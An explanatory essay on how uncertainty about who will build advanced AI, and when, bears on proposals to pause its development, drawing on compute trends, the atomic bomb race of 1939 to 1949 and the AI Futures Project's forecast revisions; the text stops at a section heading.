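# Not knowing who will build advanced AI, or when, and what that means for pausing its development

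## The question and the terms it needs

A pause, or moratorium, on artificial intelligence (AI) halts a defined kind of AI development for a set time or until some condition is met. Most proposals concern advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, or superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains. People who want a pause mostly fear that developers do not yet know how to keep such systems under human control.

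Nobody can say with confidence which company or state will build advanced AI first, or in what year. Some people conclude that a pause cannot work, because an unwatched rival would carry on. Others conclude that development should stop sooner, because nobody can tell how close the danger is. Others conclude that governments should make a deal now, while none of them knows who would win.

### When and who

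"When" means the date AI reaches a stated milestone, so the answer depends on the milestone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who put a 50% chance on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research run from 2028 to 2033. These forecasts don't conflict, because they concern different events. A forecast of this kind is called a timeline, and it works best as a probability distribution, with some chance by 2028, more by 2035, and some left over for much later or never. A headline date is often only the median, which means the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the milestone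 comes later or never.

"Who" means the company or state that builds advanced AI first. The obvious candidates are the frontier developers, the organisations whose best models are among the most capable in existence. But lists of candidates become outdated. Rendall and colleagues mention a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at human-level general AI. Anthropic, now one of the leading developers, did not start until 2021. The first to build advanced AI may likewise be a company that does not exist yet, or an unannounced state programme.

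Who will build advanced AI and when it will be built are separate unknowns, though each affects the other. If it is a year away, the builder will probably be someone who already has the chips and the staff, but if it is fifteen years away, the builder is much harder to predict.

In a paper that appeared in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues argue against the idea that the United States should race China to superintelligence. Their "triple risk" is losing the race, provoking a war (possibly nuclear), and losing control of the AI itself. They observe that "at most one party could win" and that nothing guarantees it would be the United States. Saying that the winner is uncertain is a weaker claim than saying that all contenders have equal chances, and the difference matters for any bargain between them.

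### Compute, algorithms and secrecy

AI models improve through more compute and better methods. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI, often counted in arithmetic operations. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. Barnett (2025) describes control of compute as a central way to govern AI. A government can set a compute threshold and then monitor training runs above it, require developers to report them, or ban them.

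Compute matters for predicting when advanced AI will be built because forecasters rely on its growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that the length of task AI can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, along with compute, and ask how forecasts change if compute growth slows before 2030. Compute also affects who might build advanced AI first, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which for now limits the number of serious contenders.

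How long it stays short depends on algorithmic progress, and estimates of that progress vary widely. Scher and colleagues use the historical figure of a threefold fall each year in the compute needed for a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the fall at about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025, counting the compute a follower needs to match a level someone else has already reached.

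Suppose a capability requires 10^26 operations today. If that number falls threefold a year, it will reach 10^24 in a little over four years. At sixfold a year that takes about two and a half years, and at MIRI's rates between 13 and 20 months. The estimates cover different periods and different parts of training, so averaging them would make little sense. But a government trying to predict when a second or third tier of developers could repeat today's best work would get very different answers depending on which estimate it used.

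Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The rate of progress can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, so dates forecast from the earlier trend would have been too late.

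Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. It could make advanced AI arrive sooner and let whoever starts first widen their lead. Copying helps others catch up. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so acquires part of its ability. Anyone can also download and run an open-weight model, because its maker has published the trained parameters.

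Secrecy hides much of this from outsiders. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, acknowledges in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share data on how their training is improving. Kaplan published some of Anthropic's data in December 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), identified three unreleased models in the data. The newest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, against 179.4 for its best public model, so people who had ranked Anthropic by its public models had been judging it by an older generation.

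Outside assessors see more, but they cannot report everything they find. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Even with access, assessors may struggle to measure what a model can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure, even in public models. A state that wants to hide its AI programme will presumably reveal much less than a company that invites assessors in.

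### The argument that a pause cannot work

A pause restrains only those who take part, and nobody can list everyone who would need to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Rendall and colleagues add the problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, which is that when many parties can each act alone, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for all.

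No one can see how far the rivals have got, either. As Rendall and colleagues put it, AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles. The relevant quantity is the lead, which is the time the runner-up would need to reach the leader's present capability. A developer that stops may not know whether its lead is two years or two months.

The remaining unknown is when advanced AI will be built. If everyone knew it was twenty years off, the leading developer could stop for a year at little risk. Since nobody knows, another developer could finish during any month of a pause.

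So whoever stops risks falling behind at the worst moment. Scher and colleagues accept this, though they want a halt. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might hold for a couple of years before the next contender caught up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes the more general claim that a follower overtakes any leader whose progress is slower than the follower's own research, unless the leader finishes first.

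The argument also depends on a value judgment, that losing to the rival would be worse than whatever the pause would have prevented. Its defenders do not always state this judgment, but Amodei does. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Rendall and colleagues weigh the same outcomes differently. They argue that if the winner cannot control the AI it has built, everyone loses, and it hardly matters who built it.

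The effect of a pause also depends on whether the rival's speed is independent of the leader's. Readers of Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025) debated this. The researcher Carl Shulman objected that an American slowdown without a binding agreement narrows the gap with China, and so leaves less slack for safety work when it matters most. A commenter called Larks suggested three ways this might be wrong. China might gain a commanding lead and have more slack than anyone had before. It might feel less hurried and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had been copying American models and smuggling American chips. Shulman thought the first two unlikely and granted some truth to the third, but still expected the gap to narrow on balance.

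These considerations weigh most heavily against a unilateral pause, in which a single developer or state stops regardless of what its rivals do. But such a pause need not be permanent. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes pausing as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then negotiating. Under this proposal, if China proves determined to race anyway, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

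### Two arguments that run the other way

Scher and colleagues conclude from the same uncertainty about dates that the world should stop early. The field has no reliable way to predict when a model will become dangerous, so any attempt to stop just in time may overshoot. Overshooting is also hard to undo. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments must control running it as well as further training, which takes far more intrusive inspection. Meanwhile, chips spread, and states that probably have no large secret AI facilities today may build them. Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, made a political version of the point in reply to Sharpe, arguing that a campaign for a perfectly timed pause is less realistic than a campaign for one now.

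One drawback of stopping early is years without the medicines and other benefits that better AI might bring. Shulman's objection also applies here. If a leader can slow down only for a limited time before rivals catch up, doing so early leaves less time to slow down when the systems are most dangerous. Whether it is better to stop early therefore depends on whether the pause is unilateral and whether stopping now uses up the chance to stop later.

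The other argument is about not knowing who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses the "veil of ignorance", John Rawls's idea of choosing rules before knowing one's own place under them. A state might well prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. The United States and China could therefore both gain by promising to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They would need to do this before the race is over, because the winner would have no reason to offer anything afterwards.

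Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of two powers that each have even odds of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1, and that value every tenfold gain equally. Each would consider the gamble worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would prefer an even split, which gives them 5,000 each. A side gains less from an even split as its chance of winning rises, and above about 92% it would refuse one, though some less equal deal would still suit both. So the argument requires real doubt about who will win and rough agreement between the two sides on the odds.

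A deal to share the winnings has two further weak points. First, a state that becomes confident of winning has a strong reason to break the deal, and secrecy makes it hard for others to detect this in time. Second, a promise to share does not by itself slow anyone down. To support a pause, one must also show that states willing to share would prefer to wait. Formal models such as the one in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) are attempts to show this.

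### Four kinds of restraint

Proposals to hold back AI development require different knowledge to work. A fixed-length pause, such as the six months requested in a 2023 open letter, needs only a start date and a definition of the work that must stop. It is easy to announce and has a clear end date, but it ends then whether or not anyone has solved the problem that prompted it.

A capability trigger starts a restriction when models reach a tested level of ability, whatever the year. It removes the need to forecast a date, but the restriction then depends entirely on the test, which is a problem if the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. The two designs can be combined. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, suggests that technical benchmarks and an expert panel should trigger a one-month American pause, during which nations would meet to agree on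 rules.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development. In Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the purpose of pacing is to give risk prevention time to keep up. A developer that paces itself gives up less of its lead than one that stops, but it also gains less time.

A treaty is an agreement between states, and it can contain any of these. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a limit on the size of training runs could be mild enough to slow progress or strict enough to stop it. Either way, the parties would need verification, a way to check that the others comply. The main worry is a covert project, meaning AI development that one party hides in breach of the agreement.

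Even if everyone fully complied with a pause, the situation would keep changing. *Agreements Have a Clock* considers a follower six months behind a paused frontier. If the follower gains as much compute as the leader during the pause, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, even though the capability gap has not changed. A treaty also needs a condition for ending. Nobody can yet specify what adequate preparation for advanced AI would be, so *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) raises the possibility of a first stage, with restrictions already in force, that lasts until somebody can.

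Eight cases put these arguments to the test, each at a different point.

| Case | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949 | Whether rivals' progress stays out of sight, and what governments do when they misjudge it |
| The AI Futures Project's forecasts, 2025 to 2026 | Whether anyone can know the date |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and the gap between American and Chinese developers | Whether observers can identify the rivals and measure the lead |
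| Formal models of races | Whether doubt about who is ahead makes competitors race harder or accept common rules |
| The 2023 call for a six-month pause | Whether an unknown date is a good reason to stop early |
| OpenAI's charter and Anthropic's scaling policy | Whether a developer keeps a promise to stop when rivals might overtake it |
| The company slowdown of autumn 2026 | Whether one developer can slow down without losing its lead, and whether others follow |
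| Proposed treaties and the talks between the United States and China | Whether states can see enough of each other's work to trust a halt, and whether they will agree to one before the winner is known |

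## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949: a failed publication ban and two misjudged rivals

Historians can now compare what each side in the race to build the atomic bomb believed about its rivals with what those rivals were doing. American and British scientists feared a German bomb when they began, but Germany then chose not to build one. American analysts later thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Before either mistake, a few physicists tried to stop the knowledge from spreading.

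That knowledge concerned fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, which physicists around the world heard about in January 1939. If each split released enough neutrons to split further nuclei, a chain reaction would follow, which might drive a power station or a bomb, but nobody yet knew how many it released.

### The attempt to stop publication

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves (Weart, *Scientists with a secret*, 1976). He expected most people to find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". His British colleagues thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

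After the discovery of fission, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men had wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought that meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

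On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, saying he might cable later if the Americans agreed to hold back their results. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons. They believed that laboratories everywhere were pursuing the same result, but according to Weart only one other group, at Columbia, was running a similar experiment.

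The Columbia physicists had found the neutrons too, and Szilard persuaded Fermi to ask the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the physicists in Paris with a fuller plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would postpone printing, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy could last but went along. By early April the main group still to agree was the French.

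Joliot's group first replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. But the Washington group had seen a different and harmless kind of neutron, as Szilard explained by return cable. Joliot decided to publish anyway. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his group thought a bomb was many years off, if it was possible at all. They also could not believe that everyone would honour an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others broke it, the French would lose the credit, and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power.

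On 22 April *Nature* printed the French team's estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The team had published partly because they feared competitors. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, and others wrote to the German education ministry and war office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

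A ban took hold in the United States a year later, and the physicists ran it themselves. In April 1940 the government's uranium committee offered Szilard only an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld his own calculations for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons and so was suitable for a reactor, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded Fermi to agree. In June, as the German army overran France, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission.

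The carbon measurement was probably the most valuable result they withheld. German scientists measured carbon later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained enough of. So a ban in a single country, a year late, may still have slowed Germany's work considerably. But the ban covered only publication. Fermi and Szilard kept working, so it protected an American lead rather than pausing development.

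The secrecy also alerted Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force. He noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics, inferred that the United States had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. His evidence was public. TIME magazine reported the "voluntary censorship" of American scientific journals and remarked on how thin they had become.

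The letter's effect is doubtful. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing a history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1995, wrote that it might have made no difference by itself, because Soviet spies had meanwhile obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter.

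### The German bomb that did not exist

At first, the Allies had good reasons to fear a German bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, had stayed in Germany. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on the bomb, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones were due. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no access to intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that German physicists knew as much as his own did and might have started sooner. The warning also supported his case for a faster American programme.

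At about the same time, Germany decided not to make the bomb a priority. German officials and scientists thought it would take immense resources that the country could hardly spare, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, the historian whose book Peierls had reviewed, describes a 1942 meeting at which the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Heisenberg what resources he needed. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer thought the physicists weren't serious. Historians still argue about whether Heisenberg misunderstood how much material a bomb needs, did not care to find out, or hid what he knew. Compton was roughly right about what the Germans knew, but he wrongly assumed that they would also make the bomb a priority.

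By the end of 1943, British intelligence, which had a spy inside a German scientific publishing house, had concluded that the German bomb project was making no real progress. Heisenberg's movements were too easy to trace for a secret weapons project, and nobody could find the factories that a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but wrote that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". The British had only failed to find a project, and Groves wanted every contrary report explained before he accepted their conclusion.

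Groves sent a mission called Alsos to follow the Allied armies into Europe and inspect German laboratories. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from documents, interviews and tests of river water that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Years later, Goudsmit called the documents "irrefutable", in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. But at the time, according to Wellerstein, he wanted further confirmation, and Groves was not fully convinced until Allied troops had captured the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945.

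By then the project no longer depended on the threat from Germany. The war secretary, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress in February 1944 that the country was "probably in a race with the enemy", but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American war research, had told President Roosevelt in 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they meant to use the bomb on Japan. Wellerstein describes this as a gradual change from building a deterrent to building a weapon for first use against a country that had no bomb.

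Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was the only scientist to leave when the threat of a German bomb disappeared. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, Rotblat asked to go home, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

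Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. Most often they said they wanted to see whether the theory worked. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. In his view even these were a minority, and most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used. Security officers at Los Alamos had forbidden him to discuss why he was leaving, so his example could not have persuaded many others.

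### The Soviet bomb that came early

After the war, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had to estimate when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces its analysts' estimates.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Some time from 1950 to 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
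| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these estimates. Over three years of further work, the estimates had become more precise but less accurate. The "most probable" date was almost four years too late. The "earliest" date, mid-1950, was about ten months too late, and the analysts had called it only "remotely possible" in the July 1948 text, which the Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reproduces.

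The main cause was a mistaken belief that the Soviet Union lacked uranium. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little ore of any quality. Analysts treated this as a firm limit on the Soviet programme and discounted evidence against it. In early 1947 a source in a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the entire United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts replied that the Soviets did not have enough ore for a programme of that size.

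They explained away other signs as well. By July 1949 they had evidence that the Soviets had completed what looked like a plant for extracting plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb. They suggested, in a declassified estimate held by the National Security Archive, that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had any plutonium to extract.

Steury also blames the habit of measuring Soviet progress against the American timetable, but that seems too harsh. In June 1947 the analysts thought that the Soviets had, at best, a small experimental reactor like the one Fermi had started in Chicago in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to a bomb test, and 31 months from June 1947 is January 1950, which the analysts called the lower limit. But Peierls dates the first Soviet reactor to December 1946, and 31 months from then is July 1949, a month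 before the actual test. So the method works well with the right starting date. The analysts went wrong by treating the American pace as the worst case, when the Soviets matched it.

Espionage helped the Soviets keep that pace. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. According to Steury, CIA analysts believed until at least 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the American project. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) reports that how much they gained is a sensitive subject in Russia, because it affects whether Soviet scientists deserve the credit. In his later interview, Holloway says those scientists could have built a bomb without the spies, though more slowly. In 1941 two of them had already used a paper openly published by Peierls to calculate that a bomb might need only about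 ten kilograms of material. The Soviets also had to build their own mines and factories. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, many of them digging for uranium.

The American government learned of the test only because it had recently begun to fly aircraft with air filters over the northern Pacific. *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr, 2009) describes how one of these aircraft picked up radioactive debris in early September. The analysts were so cut off from this work that they repeated the 1953 date three days before President Truman announced the test. The CIA's director then told Congress that the estimate had been wrong by only a "few months", which was roughly right for the earliest date but far off for the most probable one.

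After the Soviets built an atomic bomb sooner than expected, American advocates of the far more powerful hydrogen bomb argued that the Soviets might already be ahead in developing one. Truman approved its development in January 1950, though the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers had advised against it.

### How far the analogy holds for AI

The comparison with AI is weakest on copying. Fuchs gave the Soviets a design, but they still needed four years to make the plutonium and build the bomb. Someone who steals the trained parameters of an AI model has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it. A rival can also gain part of a model's ability without theft by training its own model on the outputs, which is called distillation, and anyone can download an open-weight model. So the leader in AI can lose its lead much faster than the United States lost its nuclear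 monopoly.

Governments built the bomb in secret and had no customers, whereas private companies build most of today's leading AI models and sell access to them. A rival can therefore learn far more from using a competitor's product for a week than Groves could learn about Heisenberg's work. This makes a mistake as large as the one about Germany less likely for products already on sale, but not much less likely for unreleased models or a secret state programme. A bomb test also scatters debris that an aircraft can collect, which proves that a country has the bomb. No single event would show as clearly that someone had built advanced AI.

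Uranium was a nearly ideal bottleneck for bomb-building because it is physical, scarce and impossible to copy. Groves claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled roughly 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. But Stalin told his scientists to spare no expense, and within a year they had found large deposits in eastern Germany. The shortage probably slowed the Soviets down, but it also led the Americans to overestimate how long a Soviet bomb would take. Forecasts of a rival's progress based on a bottleneck, including the supply of advanced chips, have to allow for what the rival will do once it decides to spend whatever it takes.

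The two misjudgements also ran in opposite directions, so assuming that rivals are closer than they look would have improved estimates of Soviet progress but worsened estimates of German progress. People who argue against a pause because a hidden rival may be close can cite this decade, and so can people who reply that such fears are usually exaggerated.

The history of the bomb gives less support to the assumption that rivals carry on at the same speed whatever the leader does. The Soviet project had perhaps a thousand people in early 1945, and Stalin turned it into a crash programme only after Hiroshima. Germany gave the bomb a low priority partly because it expected everyone else to fail. If the United States had stopped in 1942, both might well have stayed slow. Britain might not have, since it had decided in 1941 to build a bomb. Nobody in Washington could have known this at the time,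 so an American president would have had to stop without knowing whether Germany would stop too.

The publication ban nearly succeeded in 1939 because it needed so few people to agree. Two laboratories had the crucial result, and a few journals controlled its release. Weart suggests that the French might have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American scientist had written to them about it. A pause in AI would need many more parties to agree, most of which answer to investors. Like the French group, they would worry less about any particular rival than about whether everyone else would keep the agreement.

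Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined the project to stop Hitler from getting the bomb first, but nobody had agreed beforehand what to do if he wasn't trying to build one. By the time they learned that he wasn't, the project had other purposes and thousands of people working on it. A developer that says it is racing only because a dangerous rival might win could avoid this problem by stating in advance what evidence about the rival would make it stop.

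## Forecasting when: the AI Futures Project's moving dates, 2025 to 2026

Some people who forecast advanced AI publish their estimates, so outsiders can check the reasoning, which they could not do with the CIA's secret estimates of the Soviet bomb. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which, during 2027, AI takes over all coding at a leading company and then becomes superintelligent. The group has since revised its dates four times. The first revision delayed them by years, and the other three moved them earlier.

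The milestone has changed along with the dates. In April 2025 it was the superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of a company with 30 times as many coders, each as good as the company's best and 30 times as fast. The group then switched to the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November 2026 it focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher, which also decides which experiments to run and what to learn from them. A company would rather use only these AIs than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

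| Published | Milestone | Median date | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 to 2028 in the group's model, 2030 in Lifland's own view | First forecast |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland 2032 | A new model in which AI speeds up research less |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Faster progress on coding tasks |
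| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 | New methods using coders' productivity and company revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | "Likely" in 2027, according to all the authors | Evidence from inside Anthropic |

The group also forecasts when Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive, meaning AI that equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. That would count as advanced AI by almost any definition.

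### From the length of a task to a date

Until August 2026, the group's method started from METR's time horizons. METR gives models software tasks and compares the results with how long each task takes a skilled person. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person three hours. METR (2026) reports that, on its first set of tasks, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

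To turn this into a date, a forecaster needs the current horizon, the doubling time, and the horizon required for an Automated Coder. The number of doublings remaining is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the required horizon to the current one. Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the time left.

The best models reached an 80% horizon of three hours in April 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Suppose an Automated Coder must handle tasks that take a person a full working year, or 2,000 hours. That horizon is 667 times as long, so reaching it would take about 9.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take a little over three years.

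| Doubling time | Required horizon: one working year | Required horizon: three working years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | June 2029 | December 2029 |
| 5.5 months | August 2030 | April 2031 |
| 7 months | October 2031 | September 2032 |

Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to four and the required horizon from three years to one. In this simple version, these two changes bring the date forward by almost two years.

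Forecasters can reasonably disagree about both the doubling time and the required horizon. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, so the estimate depends on how far back one looks. The required horizon is close to a guess. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough for an Automated Coder or whether it would need one of 100 years. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach one month in March 2028 and 100 years in August 2031.

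Errors in estimating the current horizon matter less. The top of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. A bigger problem is that METR is running out of long tasks. It had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the rest would take. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared in 2026, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its 50% horizon was about 40 hours, although METR's longest task took 30.

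The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) adjusts the simple trend. Growth in chips and staff may slow, which would delay the date. Each doubling of the time horizon may also be easier than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. When Kokotajlo assumed steady doublings instead, his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the recent four-month doubling time, it moved earlier, to 2030.

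The remaining adjustment is for AI that speeds up AI research. Automating code lets a company set up experiments faster, but it still has a limited number of chips to run them on, so faster coding helps less and less. The next gains come from what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. New ideas also become harder to find, but if taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, causing an intelligence explosion. The group ran thousands of simulations with different settings to allow for its uncertainty. With its December 2025 median settings, each doubling from taste alone would take 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of the simulations the doublings got faster.

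### Why the dates moved before November

The December 2025 revision came mostly from correcting the model. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group attributed about two of those five years to a lower estimate of how much AI contributes to research before it fully automates coding. The old model had left out the fact that discoveries get harder to find, and a bug made it overestimate how much AI would help between today's systems and the superhuman coder. Slower expected growth in chips and staff added about a year, and counting the chips needed for experiments added about another. Revised settings added the last year, and only 0.6 years of that came from progress being slower than the group had expected.

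A careful group that published its work had therefore been wrong by several years, for reasons that had little to do with AI's actual progress. Lifland had suspected that the model contained mistakes nobody had found yet, so in April 2025 he put his own median about a year later than the model's.

The next revision did respond to events. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, cited newly tested models that had kept to the fast trend, and Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In December he had thought a slowdown within a year or two more likely than not, because he expected that companies could not keep increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as fast as they recently had. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI ability and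 found strong evidence of acceleration in three.

By August the group wanted a method that did not depend on guessing the required horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

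This method has its own weakness, because estimates of the current uplift differ widely. A METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, put it at about 4. The method gives a date of May 2029 with a starting uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with 4.

The group found it somewhat encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue all suggested similar dates. Its members still gave wide 80% ranges for the Automated Coder, with Kokotajlo's running from January 2027 to April 2030 and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

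### The November surprise

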